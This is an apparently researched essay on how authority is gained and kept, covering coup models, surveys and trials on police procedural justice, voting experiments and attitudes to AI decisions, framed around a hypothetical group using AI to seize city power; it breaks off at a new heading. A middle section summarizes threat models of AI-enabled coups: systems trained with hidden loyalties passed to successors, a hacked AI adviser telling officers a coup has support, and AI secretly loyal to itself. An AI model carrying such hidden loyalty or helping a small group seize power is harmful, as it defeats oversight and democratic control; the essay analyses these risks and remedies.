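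Suppose we observe that the head of the water department complies whenever she thinks the twelve have a better than even chance of winning. A conviction worth 1 would explain this, and so would a bribe of 1 that she receives in advance and keeps whatever happens. Fear would also explain it, if the twelve were known for punishing officials who had refused them. If refusing a group that goes on to win costs her 2, complying is better whenever 4*p* − 3 > −2*p*, which again means a chance above 0.5. A researcher who reported that she complied because the twelve were legitimate would have told us almost nothing about which of these explained her choice.

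As Hurd noted, though, such motives lead to different behavior when conditions change, and the game shows when fear stops producing compliance. A group that fails will not punish anyone, so a person who is sure the group will lose will not comply out of fear, however harsh the threatened penalty. She would comply if she believed strongly enough that the group was entitled to rule. Marquez seems right that researchers should keep the mechanisms separate, but belief in a ruler's entitlement is then one of them, and it deserves a name because it has its own effects.

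Another defense of the concept is that legitimacy helps people agree on which institution to support. The philosopher Allen Buchanan developed this idea before Marquez's article appeared, so it answers him only indirectly. *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence* (Maffettone and Ulas 2019) explains and extends it. A state coordinates people's behavior, for example to keep order. It can do this easily only if people first agree on the standards an institution must meet to be given that role. Buchanan calls this agreement metacoordination. He thinks the question is whether *we* should treat an institution as having a certain standing, rather than whether I should support it.

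In the city, the standard might be that officials obey whoever the council has appointed. An official who knows that her colleagues accept this standard can predict what they will do, even if she thinks the council is foolish. Her estimate of *p* then comes from a rule everyone knows rather than guesses about a hundred other people. Maffettone and Ulas describe legitimacy in this role as an "enabling constraint". The institution must meet certain conditions, and in return it can work without constantly using force or appealing to people's interests.

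Buchanan's account is a theory of how people ought to agree on standards, and it requires the process of agreement to be morally defensible. It is not evidence that real officials behave this way. Any shared standard would be enough to predict obedience, including a bad one such as birth into a royal family.

A standard can coordinate people only if they can see whether an institution meets it. In *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, Brinkmann (2023) argues that ordinary people may have no feasible way to find out whether a government is morally legitimate. One reason is that injustice can defeat legitimacy yet be hard to see. He describes a student who drops out of college after subtle discrimination, while the dean, the tutors and perhaps even the student conclude that he lacked talent.

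A group that relies on AI could face a similar problem when outsiders can't check its forecasts. Suppose the twelve are right that the reservoir will run dry without a ban, but their forecast is too complicated for anyone else to verify. On some theories, they might then be entitled to impose the ban. But the officials would still have nothing visible to agree on, so they would probably fall back on a vote or a letter of appointment. This gives procedures an advantage over performance, regardless of which leads to better decisions.

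### Arms, command and proximity

So far every official has counted equally, but in the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) they count very unequally. The paper treats a coup as a coordination problem among members of the elite, where a person's weight comes from arms, command and proximity. In the model, a general with tanks near the palace may decide the outcome, and adding more people, even another thousand in the square, makes no difference.

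In Capozza's model, plotters also choose when to move, and they act as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of hanging. The share of coups that succeed therefore reflects how much plotters value winning relative to how much they dread losing. The data that Baker and colleagues use cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Coups were attempted in 839 country-years and succeeded in 376 of them, or 45%. By Capozza's reasoning, this rate means that plotters value winning slightly more than they dread losing, and it provides very little evidence of how legitimate the governments they attacked were.

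He also changes the payoff for staying out. In the water department's game an official who refused was always safe, but in Capozza's model the losers are purged, so undecided people hurry to join. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters, up to a point. Purges also harm whoever carries them out, and a junta can become so frightening that nobody thinks it worth joining. Terror protects a regime when it is aimed at particular opponents but tends to bring the regime down when it is indiscriminate, presumably because people who may be shot whatever they do have little to lose by joining a plot.

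The data on coups don't settle the claim about numbers, because they fit both the idea that wide support helps and the idea that it helps only when the supporters control something. Baker and colleagues find that 71 of the 82 coup attempts with broad or popular support succeeded, while none of the 198 narrow conspiracies did. But their dataset has no count of participants, so they infer the size of each attempt from its label. A plot that the police discover early is more likely to be labelled a conspiracy, and a coup that wins may look popular because people join the winner. The participants in their model could also be army officers as easily as ordinary citizens.

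If Capozza is right, the 200,000 people who installed the twelve's app would be no help in a fight for city hall, while one police chief would be a great help. AI that persuades the public would help a newcomer less than AI that gives it control of weapons or of the systems that relay orders. However, his model covers only taking the state. The twelve would also have to run it, which Kapp failed to do.

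### AI in place of supporters

Hume's sultan had to persuade his mamluks because he could not rule Egypt alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this need for others' cooperation, even in an established democracy. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

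The report describes three ways such AI could help a small group take power. A head of state could openly fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that put his orders first. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmaneuver everyone else. These methods can work together, since exclusive access to good advice would make it easier to get loyal systems adopted.

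A machine of this kind would obey whatever the chance of success, and it would have no convictions to act on. The remaining human officials and soldiers would still make the calculation in the game, but the presence of a loyal force would change their estimate of who would win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a tenth of the military's AI systems might be enough if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

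AI could also change the estimate directly. Drawing on work by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, Forethought argues that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable. In one of its scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of an army's personnel rely on, and use it to tell them all at once that the coup already has broad support. The officers' opinion still decides the outcome, as Hume said it would, but the plotters have manufactured that opinion.

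Soldiers and officials would be the first audiences to lose their power to refuse, and workers might follow. Forethought expects strikes to achieve little once machines can replace the strikers, so a general strike like the one against Kapp might fail. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He thinks a future junta might be able to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

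Foreign audiences would be harder to remove. A foreign government has its own army and decides whose ambassador to receive, and foreign lenders and suppliers can withhold their money and microchips. Forethought suggests that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually let its leaders dominate the rest of the world, in which case foreign states would no longer limit them either. But this requires another large assumption, and it would not help anyone who seized power in a country that had to import its AI.

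The people who decide whether to install the machines, including legislators, judges, procurement officers and engineers, would also matter, at least until the machines are in place. They would be judging a request from someone whose standing they know. Davidson points out that a president could openly ask for military AI to obey the commander-in-chief and make a legal argument for it, although Davidson thinks the argument goes against the intention of the US Constitution. A company has no such claim, so it would have to hide the loyalty it built in. A president therefore gets the means of ruling without supporters partly by using authority he already has. A group like the twelve, with no office, would be in a worse position than either the president or the company.

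Davidson also expects a president with a robot army to use as little force as he can, because it would still help him if people saw his leadership as legitimate. The president could survive without that acceptance, though.

Most published objections concern whether such a coup is feasible. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked why other people would not use their own AI to stop it. Davidson answered that they could not load their own software onto robots the government controls, or give their AI the legal powers of a ministry. Filan also argued that a company able to train a secretly loyal AI should worry that the AI was secretly loyal to itself. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, but he conceded that a company with serious doubts about its AI's loyalty would hesitate to push its systems into the army.

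Davidson himself points out that a hidden loyalty would have to survive tests that somebody might invent five years later. An automated army would also consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment, and contractors and security staff would be checking the designs for flaws. He thinks it might be impossible for one company to secretly control all these systems. These objections apply mainly to a company that has to work in secret, and much less to a head of state who gets loyal systems adopted openly.

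Forethought's proposed remedies include training AI systems to follow the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. In the terms of the game, an AI official trained to refuse unlawful orders would have a strongly negative *v* toward any usurper, and nobody could frighten or bribe it. But it would be only as good as the law it followed, and would accept a lawful appointment like Hitler's, as officials did at the time. Forethought also admits that nobody yet knows how such a system should act when authorities disagree about what is legal.

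## Surveys of why people accept an authority's decisions

The model of the water department's game didn't explain why the head official believed the twelve were or weren't entitled to give her orders. Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, has studied where such beliefs come from for decades, mostly by asking ordinary people about the police and the courts. He concluded that people's belief in an authority depends more on how it treats them than on whether it gives them what they want.

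### From fair treatment to willing compliance

Suppose a council has banned watering, and a gardener asks the water department to exempt her tomatoes. The official refuses. In Tyler's theory, she will consider whether he let her make her case before deciding (voice), whether he applied the same rule to everyone and explained it (neutrality), whether he was polite and respected her rights (respect), and whether he seemed to care about people in her position (trustworthy motives). These make up procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches decisions and treats people, rather than what it decides. If the official does well on them, she is more likely to believe that the department has the right to make such decisions. She is then more likely to obey the ban when no one is watching, which matters because the department can't monitor every garden.

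The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argued that people care how an authority refuses them because they read their treatment as a sign of their place in a group. A police officer represents the community, so a man humiliated by an officer may conclude that the community doesn't regard him as a full member. Rudeness from an outsider affects his self-respect much less. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who studied trials in the 1970s, thought people wanted to speak because speaking improved their chances of winning. That doesn't explain why people care about courtesy, and later research found that they value a chance to speak even when it cannot change the result.

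### The Chicago study

Tyler tested the theory in Chicago and published the results in his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*. According to *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984, for about 25 minutes each, and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Of those interviewed, 652 people in the first round and 291 in the second had recently dealt with the police or courts in a matter where they had a stake. Interviewing the same people twice let Tyler compare their opinions before and after an encounter.

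Tyler measured legitimacy by whether people felt obliged to obey the police and whether they trusted and supported them. Nix (2021) reports in *Procedural Justice in Policing* that people who saw the police as more legitimate complied more with the law, even after Tyler controlled for age, gender, race, income and education. Personal morality also mattered, but Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily. He has since described legitimacy's influence as about equal to that of the perceived risk of punishment, or fear in Hurd's terms.

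Tyler also found that people's view of an authority's legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought its procedures were fair. From a national survey they carried out in 2012, he and Jonathan Jackson estimated that belief in police legitimacy rises by 0.51 standard deviations when people rate the procedure in their own encounters with the police one standard deviation fairer and their other judgments stay the same. The figure was 0.10 for a lawful outcome and 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, for a favorable one. When people judged the police in their community generally, fair procedure still had the largest figure, 0.42, but the figure for lawfulness rose to 0.33.

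Hamilton admired the Chicago data but warned that Tyler's more complex models were theories and not facts, because other models might fit the same survey answers equally well. The analyses that followed people over time were the study's greatest strength, but they used the fewest people, and she thought they most needed to be repeated.

### How strong the links are

Many researchers have since asked similar questions in other places. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies, covering 95 samples and 112,313 people. It used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship.

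| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The first relationship is much stronger than the others. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.47 means that about 66% of people who rate police fairness higher than the average respondent does also rate police legitimacy higher. With no relationship, the figure would be 50%. With a correlation of 0.14, only about 54% of people with an above-average belief in legitimacy would comply more than average.

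The 0.47 correlation between fairness and legitimacy may be partly an effect of the questionnaires. Researchers often count trust in the police as part of legitimacy, and saying that officers make fair decisions is close to saying that one trusts them. Measurement may also partly explain the low figures for compliance. Most studies rely on people's reports of their own offenses or future intentions, and if nearly everyone reports a clean record, there isn't much variation to explain. Still, the pattern recurs in the 27 countries that Walters and Bolger took from the European Social Survey of 2010. The correlation between fairness and legitimacy ranged from 0.30 in Switzerland to 0.56 in Greece, while the correlation between legitimacy and compliance never exceeded 0.17 and was slightly negative in Ukraine.

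Walters and Bolger also used the studies that followed people over time to test whether fairness affects compliance only through legitimacy. They estimated a path of 0.32 from fairness to legitimacy and one of about 0.22 from legitimacy to compliance. The direct path from fairness to compliance was almost exactly zero. Multiplying the first two gives 0.07, so a person one standard deviation above average in her view of police fairness would be 0.07 standard deviations above average in compliance. This fits Tyler's order of events, but the effect is small and the estimate comes from only 12 samples, some of which lacked one or two of the correlations.

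### Shared identity

A larger meta-analysis in 2023, which covered only the police, pooled 123 studies with 200,966 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between fairness and legitimacy. It also tested Tyler and Lind's idea about groups by including social identity, meaning how far people identify with the police or with a community the police represent. Identity correlated with legitimacy almost as strongly, at 0.39, and with fairness at 0.36.

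Fair treatment may lead people to accept a group's authorities partly by making them feel that they belong to the group. Nineteen samples had the data to test this. The path from fairness to this sense of identity was 0.31 and the path from identity to legitimacy was 0.25, which gives an indirect effect of about 0.08. The direct path from fairness to legitimacy was 0.43, so identity carried roughly 15% of the total effect. Most of these samples came from Britain and Australia. The analysis also assumed the order of events, and people who already feel at home in a country might just be readier to think well of its police.

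Identification with the police correlated with legitimacy at 0.55, more strongly than identification with a nation or community did. This helps explain protesters who are proud of their town but see the officers in front of them as hostile outsiders.

### Nagin and Telep's objection

Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, point out that researchers following Tyler have often read the correlation between fairness and legitimacy as clear evidence that fairness causes legitimacy. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, dispute that reading, as they did in a 2017 essay. They accept that the correlations exist but doubt that police can make people more law-abiding by treating them more fairly.

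One reason for doubt is reverse causation. Someone who already thinks the police are legitimate may give an officer the benefit of the doubt and call an ordinary traffic stop fair. Someone who shoplifts may decide the police are unfair because that makes the shoplifting easier to excuse. People's behavior may also affect how officers treat them. Nix describes an experiment in which officers read about a routine encounter, and those who read about a disrespectful and noncompliant citizen were less likely to think it important to treat the citizen fairly. Walters and Bolger cite a study by Walters of young men with long records of delinquency. Belief in legitimacy at 18 predicted views of fairness at 19, but views of fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19.

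Another reason is that something else may cause both answers. Nix gives the example of people with strong ties to family and work, who tend to obey the law and to think well of the police. He also cites evidence that opinions of the police partly reflect a broader sense of how fairly people in society treat one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that this general sense had a correlation of 0.7 with both perceived police fairness and legitimacy. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.49 between fairness and legitimacy, slightly more than Walters and Bolger found, even if no officer's conduct had ever changed anyone's mind. Researchers try to adjust for such causes, but they can adjust only for the ones they have measured.

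Nagin and Telep say their main point is about how people form opinions, though some readers took them to be complaining about a lack of randomized experiments. They argue that views of the police come from a "lifetime accumulation" of history, culture, community and family, so a few polite encounters may change little. They also think laws against robbery and assault are so firmly accepted that police manners will hardly affect how many people commit these crimes. This argument seems weaker for something like a watering ban, since most people see nothing wrong with watering a garden until somebody forbids it. Their willingness to stop may depend much more on who forbade it. Nagin and Telep still favor fair treatment, which they value whether or not it reduces crime.

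Tyler largely agreed in 2017 that there were few experiments on policing, but he thought experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to justify going ahead with reform. A 2005 review counted more than 700 articles on procedural justice in social psychology and found similar effects on compliance and cooperation in experiments and surveys. A 2013 review of 493 studies, mostly about workplaces, linked fair procedures to trust in management and to cooperation. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether results from workplaces and laboratories apply to policing. Trials of police training can test this more directly.

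*Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner, 2019) tested for reverse causation by combining a long-running survey with an experiment. Nearly 400 young people in New Hampshire, whose opinions of the police had been recorded in earlier years, read about a boy named Edward who asks for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons and in others he cuts him off. The versions also differ in whether the police always enforce the rule or gave a friend a permit because his parents knew an officer.

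Listening and impartiality both made readers rate the officer as much fairer, while their earlier belief in police legitimacy made almost no difference. This counts against one form of reverse causation, in which people see the police as fair because they already consider them legitimate. Readers who had reported more delinquency did rate the officer as less fair in two of the three comparisons. The story was fictional, though, and Trinkner did not test whether fair treatment makes anyone obey the law. The result is also in tension with Walters's study, where young men's general views of fairness did follow their earlier belief in legitimacy. Perhaps people judge a particular incident by its details but rely on their existing opinion when asked about the police in general.

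### Keeping standing and gaining it

Nearly everyone in these surveys was judging an institution that already had recognized authority. A Chicago driver might have thought an officer was rude or had no good reason to stop him, but he knew that stopping cars was part of a police officer's job. The surveys can show what strengthens or weakens belief in an established authority, but they provide much less evidence about how a group first persuades people that it has the right to give them orders.

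If one of the twelve came to the gardener's door, listened patiently to her case and then fined her, she would probably still ask what gave them the right. The importance of lawfulness in the 2012 survey suggests that courtesy would not fully satisfy her. The twelve also could not draw on earlier goodwill toward their office, as Edward's officer could. Readers who had believed more strongly in police legitimacy nearly three years before the experiment also thought that officer more legitimate, even after Trinkner accounted for his behavior. In a dispute between the twelve and the council, people's existing beliefs about legitimacy would probably favor the council.

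AI would make some parts of fair procedure easier for the twelve. Their agents could hear all 300,000 residents, apply one rule to everybody and explain every refusal politely at any hour. But people value having a say because they believe someone has taken their arguments seriously, and residents might doubt that software had done so. The twelve would find it even harder to give residents a sense of shared identity. An official's respect is reassuring because he speaks for the city, and the twelve don't yet speak for anyone except themselves. Living in the city would help them persuade residents that they are part of the same group, which would be harder for a company running the same system from abroad.

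Having no past could also help a newcomer. If opinions of the police are hard to change because they form over a lifetime, opinions of a year-old group should be easier to change, in either direction. In that respect the twelve may be more like a new manager than a police force, and the workplace research may be the better guide to what fair treatment could do for them.

Newcomers may also need to begin with good results rather than fair procedure. Hamilton noted that revolutionary leaders usually talk about unjust outcomes, and suggested that authorities facing a potato shortage may not be able to gain time by letting people speak freely about it. Research in Ghana and South Africa likewise suggests that fair treatment may matter less there than how effective the police are. In a city with failing services, punctual buses might therefore do more than public hearings to win the twelve their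 first supporters. Fair procedure would become more important once they had to refuse requests, as when the first gardener asked for an exemption.

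## Experiments on fair procedure, elections and decisions made by AI

The surveys did not show whether the gardener accepts the watering ban because the official treated her fairly, or thinks he was fair because she already accepted the ban. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which officials will behave more fairly, then comparing the people they deal with to the people who deal with the other officials.

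### Three police trials

The first randomized field trial of this kind ran in Queensland, Australia, between December 2009 and June 2010. Police there stop drivers at roadblocks for breath tests that usually take less than 20 seconds. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, researchers randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to the usual procedure or to a longer script. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why they worried about drunk driving, asked for their views on police work and thanked them for their time. Researchers gave questionnaires to 21,000 drivers, and 2,762 returned them.

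Drivers who heard the script thought the police had been fairer, but the other effects were small. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports that these drivers' satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their self-reported compliance 0.07 higher, than those of drivers who did not hear it. If answers follow a bell curve, a driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than one who did not about 55% of the time and would report more compliance about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The script also made drivers more likely to say that the stop had changed their view of the police (17.4% against 12.5%), but researchers did not ask them whether the change was for the better.

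MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the result in Scotland over the Christmas season of 2013. They matched the country's 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to use the new approach. Officers had objected to a fixed script, so they got a list of key messages to work into each stop and a leaflet to hand out. Drivers returned 816 of the 12,431 questionnaires, or 6.6%.

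The intervention seems to have backfired. Ratings of the officers' fairness and of the stop as a whole rose in the comparison areas but not in the areas with the new approach. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. Belief in police legitimacy did not change significantly, though all seven outcomes the researchers measured moved in the wrong direction.

MacQueen and Bradford could not establish why. Scottish officers already talked to drivers a lot, and at least 80% of answers about the stop were favorable, so there was less to improve than in Queensland. The extra messages may have made stops too long. Officers may also have recited them from their cards, which would have made a friendly conversation sound bureaucratic. If so, the twelve could have a similar problem, because residents might notice that the AI agents were working through a checklist.

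*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) tested a much stronger intervention in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Only 28 officers took part. The researchers matched them in pairs. One officer in each pair had 40 hours of training in fair procedure, and the other had half a day on hot-spot policing. The researchers randomly divided 120 crime hot spots (residential street segments with a lot of crime) between the two groups. For nine months, the officers trained in fair procedure tried to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others focused on crime alone.

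Observers who didn't know which officers had received the training rode along on 129 shifts. They scored the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations higher on fair procedure and saw much less disrespect. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. In the six months before the trial, hot spots in both groups averaged about 18 recorded crimes each. During the nine months of the trial, the average was about 26 where the trained officers worked and 31 in the other hot spots, a difference of 14% after statistical adjustment. Residents' calls to the police were not significantly lower where the trained officers worked, and neither was recorded crime in the six months after the trial.

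The researchers also surveyed residents before and after the experiment. Residents of the areas where the trained officers had worked became less likely than those elsewhere to say that police harassed people on their street or used too much force. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how fair or legitimate they considered the police.

### Where Tyler's chain broke

In the hot-spots trial, police conduct improved and crime fell. Tyler's theory links the two through people's beliefs that the police are fair and that they are legitimate, but those beliefs hardly changed. A growing belief in legitimacy therefore probably did not cause the fall in crime. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the overall model.

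However, residents did not come to see the police as fairer, so the trial can't show whether doing so would have led them to grant the police more legitimacy. It is stronger evidence against the practical claim that a police force can raise its legitimacy by training officers than against the psychological claim that people grant legitimacy to authorities they think are fair.

Limits of the trial might explain the result. Untrained officers still answered emergency calls on the same streets and accounted for roughly half of police time there. The trial could also have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. But residents reported less police harassment, so they noticed at least some of the change in behavior. Perhaps residents can stop thinking that the police harass their neighbors without coming to believe that the police have a right to be obeyed.

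A Dutch field study found a similar gap between conduct and perception. Terpstra, of Leiden University, reports on 218 encounters in which observers recorded how police behaved and interviewers questioned the citizen immediately afterwards. There was no evidence that citizens thought their treatment was fairer when observers had rated it as fairer. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the officers' behavior wasn't assigned at random. But all the citizens had just met the officer they were judging, unlike many residents of the hot spots.

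Training does seem to change the police. In a randomized trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, it improved their views of policing and their behavior in the field (Canales et al., 2025, *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*). So the weak point is probably not officers' ability to learn fair procedure.

Earlier police programs produced a similar pattern. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) combined 41 evaluations from 30 studies, not all of them randomized. Its odds ratios compare people who experienced a program with people who did not, where 1 means no difference.

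| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and confidence | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54 to 1.99 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13 to 2.32 |
| Perceived fairness | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16 to 1.86 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85 to 2.95 |

If half the public would otherwise think the police legitimate, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the figure to about 61%. But the interval runs from 46%, a slight fall, to 75%, so the review leaves the effect on legitimacy uncertain. It is better evidence that fair treatment makes people more satisfied and more cooperative.

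### What readers of a story have in mind

Vignette experiments ask people to read a short story about an encounter with an official and then answer questions. They are cheap and let researchers control exactly what the official says, but they can mislead if changing one detail makes readers imagine others. For example, someone who reads about a rude officer might picture a rougher neighborhood and let that affect their judgment of the police. Nivette et al. reviewed these experiments and recommended placebo tests, in which researchers ask readers about things the story never mentioned. If the answers differ between versions of the story, then changing the officer's behavior also changed what readers assumed about other details.

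Two recent studies used these tests on a story about a traffic stop, which they varied in 12 ways. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) covered a representative sample of 2,003 adults in the United States. Better treatment made readers see the police as more legitimate but did not make them more willing to comply. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) repeated the experiment with Dutch residents. The LISS Data Archive's *Police procedural justice and perceptions of police legitimacy* records 2,261 responses to the questionnaire in June 2024. Fair treatment again went with greater legitimacy, at least for the officer's actions in the story. But the placebo tests failed, so some of the effect may have come from other details readers imagined.

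When the Dutch researchers asked people to explain their answers in their own words, many said they would trust and obey the officer because of what society generally expects, and not necessarily because of how he behaved. This fits Nagin and Telep's view that a few polite encounters can do little to change impressions formed over a lifetime. It also puts the twelve at a disadvantage, because society has no settled expectation that anyone will obey them.

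### Letting people choose

Another group of experiments varies how a decision is made or how an authority gets its position, but not how politely people are treated. These are closer to the twelve's problem because they test what happens when people have a say in who decides.

Forty-nine Indonesian villages were preparing in 2005 and 2006 to apply for money from a national development program. Each had to propose one general project, such as a road or an irrigation system, and one chosen only by women. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 17 of the villages to choose by plebiscite and 32 to keep the usual meetings. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, but about 48 people attended a typical meeting, and only 9 to 15 of those attending represented the hamlets. An average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible, voted in the plebiscites. Both groups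 of villages drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way.

The plebiscite did not change the types of general project that villages chose, but people liked the result much more. Olken interviewed about five people in each village. The plebiscite raised the share who said the project matched their wishes by 21 percentage points, and the share who expected to benefit from it by 18. People also rated the choice as fairer. The share who planned to contribute labor rose by 16 points, although slightly fewer planned to give money. These were only intentions, since the interviews took place before any construction.

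Olken checked whether the plebiscites had simply picked better projects, in ways that the broad categories hide. He adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet and whether it was the respondent's favorite on the list. The effects shrank somewhat but mostly remained. He also found that for the women's projects, where only women could vote, only women became more satisfied, which is hard to explain unless taking part mattered in itself.

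But voting on a project did not improve villagers' opinions of the village head or the president of Indonesia. The effect on perceived fairness was also concentrated in poorer villages. The plebiscite raised perceived fairness by about 12 points on a 100-point scale in a village near the bottom of the sample's range of household spending, but had no effect in one near the top. Olken looked for an explanation in education, ethnic divisions and political participation but found no clear pattern.

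Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, applied the same idea to the choice of an authority. In their experiment, 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities played a game in which each could keep some money or put it into a common pot that benefited everybody. Some groups had a monitor, a player who could punish those who gave too little. Some of these groups elected the monitor, and others got one by lottery. Having a monitor raised contributions, and it raised them more when the farmers had elected the monitor. Elected monitors had the same powers as those chosen by lottery, so this looks like an effect of legitimacy beyond the fear of punishment. Washington Monthly's summary of the study was that leaders need to be elected to induce cooperation. That overstates the result, since monitors chosen by lottery also raised contributions.

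People who vote for a rule may be the ones who would have followed it anyway, so the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman designed a laboratory experiment, published in 2010, to isolate the effect of the vote itself. Students in groups of four played a game in which each did better by cheating a partner, although both did better if neither cheated. They then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. A computer either counted a group's votes or decided at random whether to impose the fine, and the players knew which had happened. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but whose votes had counted in some groups and not in others. The fine's effect on cooperation was about 40% larger when it came from the vote.

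Voting can also stop a group from getting the rule it needs. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted players by how cooperative they had been in an earlier game and put the uncooperative ones together. With fixed rules and heavy punishments, even these groups contributed a lot. When the groups could vote on the rules, they failed to build an institution that kept cooperation high. The twelve might face the same difficulty, because the gardeners whose lawns need the most water would also have votes.

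In the game in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), nobody started with authority, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a newcomer's position. Every player had some power to punish others, and in some groups players could transfer that power to someone else. Groups that could not transfer power failed to stop freeloading. When transfers were allowed, players who cooperated but did not like to punish gave their power to people willing to punish in the group's interest, and cooperation lasted. A player could therefore gain authority by showing that he would use it well, but only if others chose to give it to him.

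Elections seem to work less well when they replace something people already accept. In many developing countries, unelected traditional leaders mobilize people effectively by appealing to custom. *Elections and collective action* reports that contributions to public goods fell in Liberian clans that began to elect their chiefs after the civil wars. Although the twelve would not replace a chief, they would compete with an elected council, and a separate vote in their favor might divide residents instead of uniting them behind the ban.

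### Judges, loans and parole by algorithm

If the twelve won such a vote, their AI agents would still make most of the daily decisions. Experiments suggest that people mind this less when humans stay involved. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about European Union policies made by politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. Respondents thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and its results about equally well whether politicians worked alone or with AI, but tended to regard AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

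In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. This was partly because people expected human judges to make more accurate and thorough decisions, which mattered more than human warmth. The difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand its reasoning. In some versions, people thought the AI's procedure was at least as fair as a human judge's.

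Human involvement still mattered when algorithms were accurate. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) had people rate government decisions that varied in importance, error and oversight. Putting a human in charge of the algorithm made its decisions seem more legitimate, even when they were likely to contain serious errors. It helped most in important matters such as parole, policing and health care.

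Explanations and appeals appear to have different effects. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a story about an algorithm deciding on a loan. An explanation made people feel better informed, while a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, which conflicts with Waldman and Martin's result, perhaps because people expect less of a lender than of a parole board, or because the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

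These four experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and attitudes may have shifted as people have got used to AI. They also used imaginary cases, so readers had nothing at stake in the decisions. As in the police surveys, the institution in each story, whether a court, a government or a bank, already had the right to decide, so readers were judging only whether it should be allowed to use a machine.

### What a vote adds to punctual buses

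People in the Indonesian villages became more willing to work on much the same kinds of project, and people in Dal Bó's laboratory cooperated more under exactly the same fine, so better performance cannot explain either result. Residents might therefore obey the twelve's ban more readily if it came from a vote than if the twelve imposed the same ban on their own, based on the same forecast. They would also have a reason to obey it even in months when the buses ran badly.

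Polite treatment seems to be a much weaker substitute. It improves people's opinion of an encounter and sometimes makes them more cooperative, but the police trials provide little evidence that it strengthens their belief in an authority's right to command.

The benefits of a vote probably depend on who runs it. In Indonesia, village officials handed out voting cards as part of a government program, and in the laboratory the players knew the researchers would carry out the result. The twelve could build a voting app in an afternoon, but the council's supporters might ignore it, and the losers would have no reason to accept the count. The twelve would do better to have the city's election office run the vote.

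Even if the twelve won a fair vote on the watering ban, residents might be no more willing to let them decide about planning permits, since Olken's villagers did not extend their approval of a project to the village head. The twelve would probably also have to seek approval again. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that elected authorities are most effective at securing cooperation when they have to stand for election repeatedly.

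## Experiments on whether AI can talk people into support

A fair vote on the watering ban would help the twelve only if they won it. Talking to voters one by one in a city of 300,000 would once have taken hundreds of volunteers, but AI agents could talk with every willing resident. Several large experiments have measured how much such conversations change people's political opinions. The immediate effects are large by the standards of political campaigning, but most of the change fades within months.

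### What makes a chatbot persuasive

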